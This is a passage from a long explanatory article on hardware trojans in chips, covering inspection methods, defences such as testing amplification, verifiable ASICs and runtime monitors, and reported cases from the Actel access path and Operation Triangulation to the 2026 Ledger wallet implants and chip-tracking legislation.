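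The team did not manufacture the altered processors or carry out an attack on them. The trojan also has no trigger, so anyone running a program that tried to use a forbidden resource would notice that the processor allowed it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and say a version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

They expected many functional tests to miss the swaps, but did not examine electrical tests. An ordinary scan test would probably catch the swaps. XOR and XNOR gates give opposite outputs for every input, so any pattern that makes a swapped gate's output visible should give the wrong result. Several swaps can cancel each other out for some patterns, but probably not for a whole test set. The attack is therefore most dangerous if the foundry also runs the test, or if the chip has no scan chain around the swapped gates.

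Designers can also avoid using cells that look identical. Dorschel and colleagues laid out the 28 nm processor again without the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and the loss of speed and increase in power were also below 0.05%. A foundry could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but an inspector could spot it because it would look different from every cell in the design. A design house needs to examine each cell library only once. For the 28 nm library, this took the team about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of manual work.

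### The chips nobody photographs

Even a perfect inspection destroys the chip, so the chips that go on sale are never the ones that the inspector has examined. If the foundry put the trojan in every chip, inspecting one is enough. If it altered only a fraction *f* of a large batch, the probability that *s* randomly chosen samples all miss the trojan is about

(1 − *f*)ˢ.

With 5% of the chips altered and 20 samples, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

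| Share of chips altered | Chance that 20 samples all miss | Samples needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Imaging the small 28 nm chip in the 2023 study took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need almost three months to image 59 samples. The odds of finding an altered chip are slightly better in a small batch, because each clean sample removed raises the proportion of altered chips among those left. If five chips in a batch of 100 are altered, a sample of 20 has a 32% chance of missing all five.

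The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the inspector notices the trojan only with probability *d*, the chance of missing it becomes (1 − *fd*)ˢ. In the example above, that chance rises from 36% to 60% when *d* is 50%.

Altering only some of the chips costs the attacker more, because the foundry normally needs a second set of masks. Ashok and colleagues argue that the extra cost could be worthwhile for a valuable target such as bank cards or military equipment. The foundry wouldn't have to track the altered chips, since an attack could later activate the trojan wherever it was. But the foundry would have little control over who received them, so this approach suits an attacker who wants to compromise some of many users better than one who wants to compromise a particular computer.

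Fingerprinting can make sampling more effective, because a buyer who measures every chip first can destroy and inspect the most unusual ones instead of choosing at random. The buyer is then more likely to inspect altered chips if the trojan changes the measurements even slightly, but does no better than random if the effect is far below the normal variation.

### Infrared light through the back of the chip

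The sampling problem disappears if the buyer can inspect a chip without destroying it. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1,000 nm. Andrew Huang (2023) uses this property in a method called IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), which shines light of about 1,050 nm through the back of a chip and photographs the chip with a lightly modified digital camera. The back of the chip must be exposed, but the chip can already be mounted on its circuit board.

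A year later, Huang had built a machine that scans a whole chip in minutes, which bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* describes. He wants ordinary users to take pictures with cheap equipment and compare them with reference images from the few people who own such a machine. Part of his argument is deterrence, since an attacker who expects some users to look inside their chips has less reason to spend millions on a trojan.

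The wavelength of the light limits how much detail the images can show. A microscope can separate details down to about *λ*/(2*A*), where *λ* is the wavelength and *A*, the lens's numerical aperture, is at most 1 in air. For 1,050 nm light, that is roughly half a micrometre at best. This resolution gives a reasonable chance of counting the gates on a 130 nm chip. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may be only a few pixels wide, and Huang estimates that up to a couple of dozen added flip-flops could escape notice, though the back of that chip was not polished, which blurred the image. The method can't show individual wires or changes in doping.

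Huang therefore combines infrared imaging with scan tests. A trojan can defeat a scan test alone by detecting that the test is running and using an unmodified copy of the altered logic to give the right answers. That copy needs extra gates, and the infrared image limits how many can go unnoticed. For a 22 nm chip, Huang suggests splitting the scan chain into several segments and sending each one unpredictable data, so that a circuit able to defeat the test would have to be large enough to see. Huang has not yet proved how large that circuit would have to be, and calls the combined check probabilistic.

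The two checks cover different attacks. The scan test should catch Dorschel and colleagues' swapped cells, which add nothing visible to the camera. The camera can reveal a large block of added logic that stays inactive during the scan test. A small added trigger could escape both. Two dozen flip-flops occupy about as much space as a hundred or more simple gates, enough for all of Fern's shorter triggers on a 22 nm chip. A2 would be even harder to notice, because it takes up less space than a few cells and doesn't need to respond to a scan test.

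Many commercial chips also contain spare gates, which let the manufacturer fix bugs by changing only the wiring. An attacker could use these gates for a trojan without changing the infrared image. Huang proposes connecting the spare gates to the scan chain, so that the test fails if someone has used them for something else.

The newest high-end processors are harder to inspect because power wiring on the back blocks the light. Huang knows of no reliable way to check them except X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the patterns that X-rays form after passing through the chip.

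### X-rays

X-rays can show details that infrared light can't. *LamNI* describes an instrument at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. The instrument imaged part of a chip made with a 16 nm process at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The image covered a block about 49 micrometres square and 8 micrometres deep, so covering one square millimetre would take around 400 such blocks.

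The main difficulty is that such scans are slow. According to bunniestudios, scanning "20 cubic microns" takes about three hours. Even if this means a cube 20 micrometres on each side, scanning one square millimetre would take more than ten months. Few buyers also have regular access to a synchrotron.

Smaller X-ray machines exist, but imaging finer detail with them quickly becomes impractical. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume grows with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. The X-ray source must also shrink to about the size of the smallest detail, and its output falls at least with the square of its size. Halving the size of the smallest visible detail therefore takes 16 times as many photons from a source that produces at most a quarter as many, so the scan takes at least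 64 times as long.

Better detectors save some of this time. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that speeds up a laboratory machine. With the previous detector, the machine needed about 240 hours to scan the same region. The study still concludes that the industry has "no great options" for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm. Some machines based on electron microscopes reach 100 to 150 nm, but the preparation damages the sample, so the buyer could not use the chip afterwards.

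## Can a system be made safe with chips that may be subverted?

An engineer who can't certify a chip can still limit the harm it does. Every method requires the engineer to trust something, even if only a few hundred gates or the person who makes the last change to the design.

### Denying the trigger its conditions

In 2011, Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University proposed ways to keep a trojan planted by a dishonest designer or block supplier from ever encountering its trigger conditions. A trusted engineer adds small protective circuits around each block after the design is finished, so the attacker has no chance to change them. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a later review by the Columbia group, describes how these circuits work.

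Regular power resets defeat time bombs. If a block passes tests lasting 10 million clock cycles, it contains no time bomb that goes off sooner. Cutting the block's power before each 10 million cycles are up keeps any counter inside it from getting further than it did in testing. At 1 GHz, that means a reset every hundredth of a second, while a 40-bit counter needs 18 minutes to reach its maximum. Before each reset, the chip saves whatever the block needs to continue. A dishonest designer could try to hide the count in the saved data, but the data would then also be wrong during testing, where one honest engineer might notice. Blocks with permanent memory need a different solution.

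If a trigger responds to a particular value, the chip can scramble data before the block receives it. This is easy for a block that only moves or stores data, such as a cache. The chip XORs each value with a random number on the way in and with the same number on the way out. A block that calculates needs a kind of scrambling that the chip can undo afterwards. For a block that squares numbers, the chip can multiply the input *x* by a random number *y* and divide the result by *y*²:

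(*x* · *y*)² / *y*² = *x*².

If *x* is 7 and *y* is 3, the squaring block receives 21 and returns 441, and dividing by 9 gives 49. The block never receives 7, so a trojan triggered by that value stays inactive. The Columbia group could not protect an adder this way, so they used two adders.

The chip reorders events to defeat triggers that depend on a sequence. Fifty memory reads can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, so a fixed sequence of 50 has practically no chance of arriving intact. When reordering would change the result, the chip inserts dummy reads instead.

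The group built these defences into a small microcontroller, which grew by less than 8%. The random number generator is a possible weak point. An attacker who sends zeros through an XOR scrambler gets the random numbers themselves, and a trojan that could predict later numbers could recover its trigger from the scrambled data. The group designed such a trojan and found that the prediction circuit added 22 times the original area. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) reports that an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of success still has to triple the area, which a reviewer should notice.

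These defences do not stop trojans without a rare trigger, such as Fern's queue that leaks data whenever nothing is reading from it. They probably would not stop A2 either, because its capacitor can charge in a tenth of a microsecond, long before the next reset.

A foundry could also remove the protective circuits. To detect this, Waksman adds a "beacon", a circuit that produces a recognisable pattern of power consumption when it receives a secret key. The foundry doesn't have the key, and the beacon's logic is interwoven with the protective circuits. A tester who sees the right pattern therefore has some evidence that the protection is still there.

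### Secret shares and a secret number of tests

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) develops scrambling into testing amplification, a method with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers any digital trojan, whatever its size, even if one dishonest manufacturer makes all the untrusted chips.

The system has a small trusted chip, called the master, and *λ* groups of three untrusted chips. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) describes an implementation in which the chips in each group generate random values *α*₁, *α*₂ and *α*₃ that give 0 when XORed together. To process an input *v*, the master sends *v* ⊕ *α*₃ to the first chip, *v* ⊕ *α*₁ to the second and *v* ⊕ *α*₂ to the third. The first chip has *α*₁ and *v* ⊕ *α*₃, which reveal nothing about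 *v*. The values held by any two chips in a group would together reveal *v*, so the chips may communicate only through the master.

The three chips in each group calculate with random-looking shares of the input, and a master combines their results into the group's answer. The master then takes a majority vote among the groups. Because each chip receives only random-looking data, an attacker can't send it a trigger value.

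A time bomb could still work, so a trusted tester runs each group's chips a random number of times, between 1 and *t*, and checks every result. The chips can't distinguish testing from real use. If the owner then uses the system *n* times, a time bomb gives a wrong answer in use only if it goes off during those *n* runs. The chance of this is at most *n*/*t*, because the tester chose the number of test runs at random from *t* possibilities.

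To change the system's answer, at least half the groups have to go wrong. There are fewer than 2^*λ* ways to choose those groups, and each group has its own secret number of tests. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most

2^*λ* · (*n*/*t*)^⌈*λ*/2⌉ ≤ (4*n*/*t*)^⌈*λ*/2⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In 2020, Dziembowski and colleagues corrected an error in how their original paper stated its first theorem.

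In one of Bronchain and colleagues' examples, the owner tests a system of 13 groups, or 39 untrusted chips, for a week before using it to encrypt 1 gigabit of data with AES. Their estimates imply that 13 groups run at about 32 million bits a second, so a week of testing covers about 19,000 times as much data as the owner will encrypt. With *n*/*t* = 1/19,000, the bound is (4/19,000)⁷, or about 2⁻⁸⁶. Counting the combinations exactly lowers it to the 2⁻⁸⁹ that the paper reports.

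| Data to encrypt | Testing time | Untrusted chips | Chance of a wrong answer | Gates in the master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 1 day | 15 | 2⁻⁹² | 152 |
| 1 megabit | 1 day | 21 | 2⁻⁸² | 198 |
| 1 gigabit | 1 day | 51 | 2⁻⁸⁷ | 430 |
| 1 gigabit | 7 days | 39 | 2⁻⁸⁹ | 337 |

The master has 337 gates, so it is much smaller than the circuit it protects: even a very compact AES circuit has about 2,400. The master is also far easier to inspect under a microscope than a processor is.

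The speeds behind the table are estimates. Bronchain and colleagues built a board with a master and one group of three chips, which cost $120 and encrypted 2.4 million bits a second. The larger systems assume much faster links between the chips. At the board's actual speed, a week of testing with 13 groups would still limit the chance of a wrong answer to about 2⁻⁶³. However, the board reached that speed with eight-wire links, which would push the master above 1,600 gates. The team estimates that the 13-group system would cost $640, roughly the price of the 39 chips alone.

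The biggest practical limit is that the guarantee expires after *n* uses, and a gigabit is only 125 megabytes. The guarantee also covers only digital trojans. Momin, Bronchain and Standaert showed in *Time-Modulated Hardware Trojans* that it does not cover a trojan that responds to message timing.

Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, studied a much simpler system that can use chips already on the market. The master holds 12 copies of the ordinary circuit, sends each input to some of them at random and checks that their outputs agree. If each copy first passes up to *T* tests, the system will almost certainly catch trojans that give wrong answers for much more than 1 in *T* inputs. The proof requires that the inputs are independent and that the circuit doesn't need to remember earlier ones.

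No system this simple can do much better. Suppose all 12 copies contain the same trojan, which gives a wrong answer for one input in 12 billion, and the tester runs a billion tests on each copy. The trojan has at least a 37% chance of surviving all the tests, and the copies will always agree in use. Such rare errors may be harmless in many calculations, but a single wrong output can reveal an encryption key.

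### Checking a proof of every answer

In 2016, Wahby and colleagues proposed Verifiable ASICs (custom-made chips), a design with no limit on the number of uses. A fast untrusted chip does the calculation and supplies a short proof that its answer is correct. A slower trusted chip checks the proof and releases the answer only if the proof is valid. The buyer can have the trusted chip made in an older factory that they control.

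This only saves work if checking an answer is easier than calculating it. Matrix multiplication is a simple example. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices *A* and *B* in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed result *C*, the trusted chip picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Each test takes at most about 3 million multiplications, and a wrong *C* passes it at most half the time. Twenty tests take at most about 60 million multiplications, and a wrong *C* passes all of them less than once in a million times. The untrusted chip can't prepare for the test, because the trusted chip chooses *r* after receiving *C*. Verifiable computation extends this kind of check to other calculations, but the untrusted chip must do extra work to produce a proof.

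Bronchain and colleagues point out that this approach covers more trojans than testing amplification but needs a more complex trusted chip. It also can't keep the system running if a trojan sends invalid proofs, because the trusted chip then has to withhold the answers.

A proof guarantees that the answer is right for the given input, but it doesn't limit what else the untrusted chip does with that input. If the input includes an encryption key, a trojan can leak the key through the chip's power consumption or radio emissions while every proof remains valid. It can also leak information by failing selectively, for example by supplying an invalid proof whenever a certain key bit is 1.

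Some calculations have many correct answers, which gives the trojan another way to leak. Many digital signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature. If the untrusted chip chooses that number, it can keep trying new ones until the last eight bits of the signature match eight bits of the key, which takes 256 attempts on average. Both the signature and the proof are still valid. The owner can prevent this leak by having the trusted chip choose the random number, but leaks through power and timing remain possible.

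Secret sharing protects secrets better because no untrusted chip receives the whole secret. The chips could still combine their shares if they were able to communicate directly, so Bronchain and colleagues gave each chip its own power supply and disconnected the shared programming cable after use.

### Watching the chip while it runs

The Columbia group also designed two monitors, TrustNet and DataWatch, that compare neighbouring parts of a processor. TrustNet, the simpler one, can check the decoder, which works out what each instruction means. It compares the number of instructions sent by the unit before the decoder with the number received by the unit after it. If the numbers differ, it raises an alarm, so a trojan in the decoder can't add instructions unnoticed. DataWatch also compares the type of instruction or memory access.

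Each monitor needs only one or a few gates, which an engineer can verify formally. The scheme works without anyone knowing which unit is subverted, but its basic form assumes that only one is. Two designers working together could defeat it, and so could one designer who wrote both the decoder and a unit that checks it. The group worked out which parts of OpenSPARC T2, an open-source processor, the monitors could cover. Waksman describes the monitors' overheads as low or negligible.

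BlueChip, by Hicks and colleagues, monitors the logic that unused circuit identification flags. It connects the signals on either side directly and keeps the flagged logic only for comparison. If the flagged logic's output differs from the directly connected signal, the processor is about to do something it didn't do in any test. BlueChip stops it before the result takes effect and passes the instruction to a program, which calculates the correct result from the published description of the instruction set.

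The program runs on the same processor, so it has to avoid the suspicious logic too. An early version handled a suspicious memory write by repeating it, which set off the alarm again in an endless loop. The final version writes a word one byte at a time and calculates an OR using XOR and NAND instructions.

Hicks and colleagues ran BlueChip on a Leon3 processor with Linux, and it blocked all three of their attacks. The system continued normally after two attacks, but after the third it stayed safe and got stuck because the trojan kept setting off the alarm. That trojan did not respond to the signal that should have cleared its memory.

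| Cost of BlueChip | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Running time, from the added hardware | 1.4% on average |
| Running time, from the program | 0.3% on average |
| Area | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Power | under 0.5% |
| Maximum clock speed | 5% lower in one of three versions |

These overheads are low, but BlueChip can't block a trojan that unused circuit identification misses, and Sturton and colleagues showed how to build one. The owner also has to trust the operating system and the test suite. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* adds that running the repair program on the suspect processor may cause deadlocks and give an attacker a new target.

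### Chips from different makers

A monitor that raises an alarm can shut the system down, which stops the leak but also the service. The Columbia review suggests moving the work to a compatible processor from another company, for example from an Intel chip to an AMD one, and resuming from the last known good state. The owner can also run chips from different makers side by side and compare their answers, an idea the review traces to a 1988 thesis by M. K. Joseph. Two chips are enough to reveal a disagreement and three to outvote one wrong answer, but this requires two or three times the hardware and power.

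Adding chips makes a secret easier to steal if each chip holds a copy. Suppose three suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of delivering a chip with a trojan. A majority vote can go wrong only if at least two chips have trojans, which has a probability of 2.8%. The probability that at least one chip has a trojan and can leak the secret is 27%.

The solution is to divide the key among the chips so that they can use it only together. Mavroudis and colleagues built such a system in 2017 for public-key cryptography. If each of *k* foundries has a probability *p* of delivering a chip with a trojan, and the foundries are independent, the probability that the system is secure is

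1 − *p*ᵏ.

With *p* = 10% and *k* = 3, the system fails once in a thousand cases. Bronchain and colleagues accept that this design performs better than theirs, but object that there is no agreed way to estimate *p* and that many independent foundries are hard to find. At least one whole chip must also be free of trojans, and that chip is much larger than the master in their design.

The weakest assumption is that the processors are independent. Two processors with different brand names may come from the same foundry or contain the same third-party design block, and one attacker could then put a trojan in both.

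### Making it harder to add a trojan

To insert a trojan, a dishonest foundry needs space for the added circuit and has to know where to connect it. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers, so the first foundry never receives the complete list of connections. The trusted factory can use older equipment because the upper wires are larger, but the chip has to travel between two compatible factories.

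The first foundry can often guess the missing connections because layout programs usually place connected cells close together. Bronchain and colleagues note that later attacks have overcome split manufacturing when designers use it alone.

Designers can also try to leave no room for a trojan. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists what an attacker typically needs: empty places in the rows of cells, free tracks for wires, and signals that can arrive slightly later without causing errors. The simplest defence is to fill the empty places with filler cells or spare gates, but this achieves very little because the foundry can remove most of them without affecting the chip's function. A tightly packed layout is better, but *TroLLoc* notes that A2 may need only about 20 placement sites (the small units of width into which each row is divided), and even a very dense layout has that many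 free.

Logic locking hides the circuit's function. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, which a trusted party loads into the chip after manufacture. For example, an added XOR gate passes a signal on unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The foundry can see the gate but doesn't know whether it will invert the signal, which makes it harder to find a target for a trojan. If the chip also needs the added gates to work, the foundry can't delete them to make space for one.

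An attacker may still be able to work out the key. The tool MuxLink learns how a design's ordinary gates connect and uses those patterns to guess the connections the key controls. TroLLoc combines locking with a compact layout, and Wang and colleagues report that it withstood MuxLink, three other attacks on the locking and a set of actual trojan insertions. They assume that the foundry has no unlocked chip to experiment on. This is reasonable for the first batch, but a foundry making later batches could buy an unlocked chip from the first.

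*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested these defences on 7 nm layouts. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, hardened the layouts while three experts kept developing new ways to insert trojans. The hardened layouts had to meet every timing requirement and manufacturing rule, and neither side could use filler cells or spare gates. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

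This result is more informative than a test against a fixed set of trojans, because the attackers could respond to each defence. It covers only trojans that add logic to a layout, and the teams worked on design files rather than manufactured chips. Several members of the TroLLoc team also took part, so the defenders knew the best published methods.

Two kinds of attack published in 2026, Dorschel and colleagues' cell swaps and the cell-embedded trojans from July, don't need empty space in the layout, so filling that space doesn't stop them. Logic locking might make the cell swaps harder, because the attacker has to understand the circuit to know which cells to replace.

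## Has a hardware trojan ever been found in a real product?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a designer or foundry hid a malicious circuit in the silicon of a commercial chip. The public record does include confirmed tampering with finished devices, undocumented functions that work much like trojans but may have had an innocent purpose, and allegations without physical evidence.

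### Tampered cryptocurrency wallets

The clearest recent cases of malicious insertion involve hardware wallets, small devices that protect the keys to a person's cryptocurrency. When an owner sets one up, it displays a list of words called the recovery phrase, and anyone who knows the phrase can take the money. In October 2026 the French maker Ledger confirmed that wallets from a reseller in Southeast Asia contained hidden implants (Martin, 2026, *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases*). The implants read the phrase as it appeared on the screen and sent it over the mobile phone network.

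Thieves then emptied about 315 accounts of roughly $102 million, according to figures from the research company Bitquery cited in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026). The hardware specialist Joe Grand had found simpler implants in several Ledger wallets and warned the company in March. A buyer in Germany also reported implants in two wallets from a large electronics chain. Ledger suspects that resellers bought stock from unofficial sources or resold returned devices, but the German buyer thinks someone has compromised Ledger's own supply chain.

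Ledger's authenticity check didn't protect these buyers. It relies on the wallet's security chip, which the attackers didn't alter, so a tampered wallet may still pass, according to Martin.

Grand also found two altered wallets from Ledger's competitor Trezor, which Zetter (2026) describes in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*. The attackers had replaced the microcontroller with one running their own version of Trezor's open-source program. Instead of generating a random recovery phrase, this version gave the owner one of about a dozen phrases that the attackers already knew. A choice among a dozen phrases has fewer than four unknown bits, compared with 32 in Becker and colleagues' subverted random number generator. But an owner sees only one phrase, which looks as random as any other. One buyer became suspicious only after about $50 disappeared. According to Trezor's reply to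 Grand, the other wallet also held a memory card with genuine software to pass the integrity check.

None of these is a hardware trojan in the sense used by chip researchers, because the attackers added parts to a circuit board or swapped in a standard chip with malicious software. Anyone who opens a Ledger wallet and knows what the inside should look like has a good chance of noticing the implant. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe a similar method, in which US National Security Agency staff intercepted network equipment in the post and installed implants before sending it on.

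### The Actel access path

The case most often cited as a real hardware trojan is an access path in the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip that the American company Actel sold to military and industrial customers. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods, in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, called it the first documented backdoor of its kind. It was part of the silicon and was not added by software loaded onto the chip.

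Skorobogatov and Woods found it by scanning the chip's JTAG test port for commands that the manual doesn't list. The chip's commands are eight bits long, so there are only 256 to try. A secret key protected the hidden functions, and the pair extracted it with a sensitive form of power measurement that they call pipeline emission analysis. They said an attacker with the key could read out the customer's design, change the chip's security settings or damage the chip permanently.

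Microsemi, which had bought Actel, agreed that the facility existed but denied that it was a backdoor. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* quotes the company as saying the facility is internal and used for factory testing and failure analysis. Microsemi said it disables the facility in every chip it ships, and that only the customer's passcode can open it on a chip the customer has programmed.

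The researchers replied that the passcode gives full protection only if the customer also sets a special fuse, which the company didn't tell customers about. According to Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*, they added that their technique could recover the passcode within hours. Microsemi said it couldn't confirm this without access to their equipment. SecurityWeek asked whether the pair had tested new chips or used chips that still held a previous owner's key. The answer would affect how exposed a new chip is, but it wouldn't account for the undocumented commands, which the maker had in effect acknowledged.

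A draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012, and Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, recalls blogs claiming that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor. Nothing in the published findings supports that claim. The dispute is about whether a powerful but weakly protected test function should be called a backdoor. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone put it there to betray customers.

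### A master key in contactless cards

The FM11RF08S is a contactless card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics introduced in 2020. Hotels and offices use cards of this type to open doors. The chip is compatible with MIFARE Classic, an old card system with weak encryption, and includes a countermeasure against the known attacks. In 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab was studying that countermeasure and tried authentication commands close to the documented ones. The card responded to some undocumented commands, which accepted a secret key shared by every FM11RF08S. Anyone with that key and a few minutes' access to a card can work out all the keys its owner has set.

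This combination of a hidden command and a secret key resembles the triggers in the research literature. The key has 48 bits, so a tester making 100 guesses a second would need about 89,000 years to try every value and would have practically no chance of finding it by luck. Teuwen got it by attacking the card's encryption. The hidden commands were far easier to find, because a command code is one byte long and a tester can send all 256 values in seconds.

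Teuwen then found a similar function, with a different key, in the previous generation of the card, which dates back to at least 2007. That key also works on some old cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon, which fits poorly with the theory that one Chinese company added a backdoor for its own use. It is at least as plausible that successive designs inherited or copied a test function, though Quarkslab did not establish who created the function or why.

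### Registers that only the attackers knew

Operation Triangulation was an espionage campaign against iPhones, including those of employees at the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic on its wireless network and published its findings in 2023. The attack began with an invisible message and used four previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one step, the attackers' program wrote some data, a destination address and a checksum to hardware registers that Apple had not documented and that Apple's software did not use. This let the program write to memory that the processor was supposed to protect even from a compromised operating system.

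The registers exist in Apple's A12 to A16 chips, which first went on sale in 2018. The checksum has only 20 bits, or about a million values, so it would have offered little protection against someone who knew the rest of the procedure. The hard part was knowing which addresses to use, in what order and with what data. Kaspersky thought the function was most likely meant for debugging or factory testing, or had been left in by mistake, and could not explain how the attackers had learned of it. Apple blocked access to the registers with a software update. Russia's security service accused Apple of working with American intelligence, which Apple denied.

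*rosenbridge*, by the researcher xoreaxeaxeax, describes a "hardware backdoor" in VIA's C3, an x86 processor from the early 2000s. Once a control bit is set, ordinary programs can use a second set of instructions that bypasses all memory protection, and on some systems the bit was already set when the computer started. This case is easier to explain because VIA's own datasheet mentioned an alternate instruction set for testing and debugging that could bypass these checks, though it didn't describe the instructions.

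| Function | How researchers found it | Years on sale before publication | Why ordinary tests were unlikely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actel ProASIC3 access path | tried commands on the test port | 7 | tests use documented commands |
| FM11RF08S key | tried authentication commands | 4 (about 17 for the older version) | tests use documented commands, and the key is too long to guess |
| Apple registers | analysed a captured attack | 5 | no normal software uses the registers |
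| VIA C3 instructions | read patents and tried control bits | about 15 | tests use the standard instruction set |

The manufacturers' own tests would not have flagged these functions even if they had exercised them, because such tests check a chip against the maker's design, and a function the maker intended matches that design. Outsiders could have found the Actel and Fudan commands much sooner by sending every possible code. This takes little effort, but it isn't part of functional verification or factory testing, and it works only when a short command triggers the hidden function. None of these discoveries came from comparing a chip's silicon with its layout, so they provide little evidence about whether a foundry has ever altered a chip.

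### Bloomberg's server boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had placed tiny chips on server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. The article said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips gave attackers a way into the servers. It relied on 17 unnamed sources.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine samples of its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, again with many unnamed sources, but nobody has publicly shown an altered board.

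The attack Bloomberg described is technically possible, and the Ledger implants are a working example of something similar. But an extra component on a board is much easier to find than a change inside a chip, and owners of the thousands of boards in use could X-ray them or compare them with the design drawings. No altered board has been confirmed in eight years, which is fairly strong evidence against an operation on the scale Bloomberg reported, but weaker evidence against a few altered boards sent to selected targets.

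### Nvidia's H20 and location checks

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that unnamed American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Its public statement included no measurements or circuit analysis.

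Nvidia answered that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its security chief argued a few days later that anyone who discovered such a feature, including hackers, could use it. That is a good reason for Nvidia not to add one, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Nvidia can't easily prove their absence to a buyer who has neither the RTL nor the layout, and the regulator couldn't prove its suspicion from the statements of American politicians, so the claims about the H20 remain allegations.

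American proposals to track AI chips do exist, though, because US officials want to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make it possible to verify where a chip is.

One way to do this is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most

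*d* = *v* · *t* / 2

away. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds comes from no more than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. However, anyone who extracts the chip's key can answer from near the server while the chip is somewhere else.

The Chip Security Act might not require any change to the silicon. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement.

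The chip industry's trade association called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the mandates. Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

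In July, senators moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House Republicans then published a text of the defence bill dated 8 December. It would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). The article does not mention location checks, so it is unclear whether they survived the negotiations. The defence bill was not yet law then.

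A location check that the law requires and the manual describes would not be a hardware trojan, because the buyer would know about it. But it would make suspicions harder to resolve, because a foreign buyer would know that the chip contains a function serving another government and would have no good way to confirm that it only reports a location.

### Why is the record so thin?

One explanation is that attackers rarely need trojans. Putting one in silicon requires access to a designer or foundry and many months of waiting before the chip ships. The attacker can't update it or remove the evidence afterwards, and has little control over who buys the infected chips. Software and firmware attacks avoid most of these problems. The wallet thefts support this explanation. The thieves took $102 million, which would have covered the millions that Huang expects a silicon trojan to cost, but they had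 a cheaper route. The Triangulation attackers got the benefit of a hardware backdoor by finding a function that was already in the hardware.

If this explanation is right, broad inspection of commercial chips would find few trojans or none, even with better microscopes. Hardware attacks would keep turning up late in the supply chain, as added boards and swapped parts. Attackers would tamper with the chip itself mainly when a target's software and firmware had become very hard to break.

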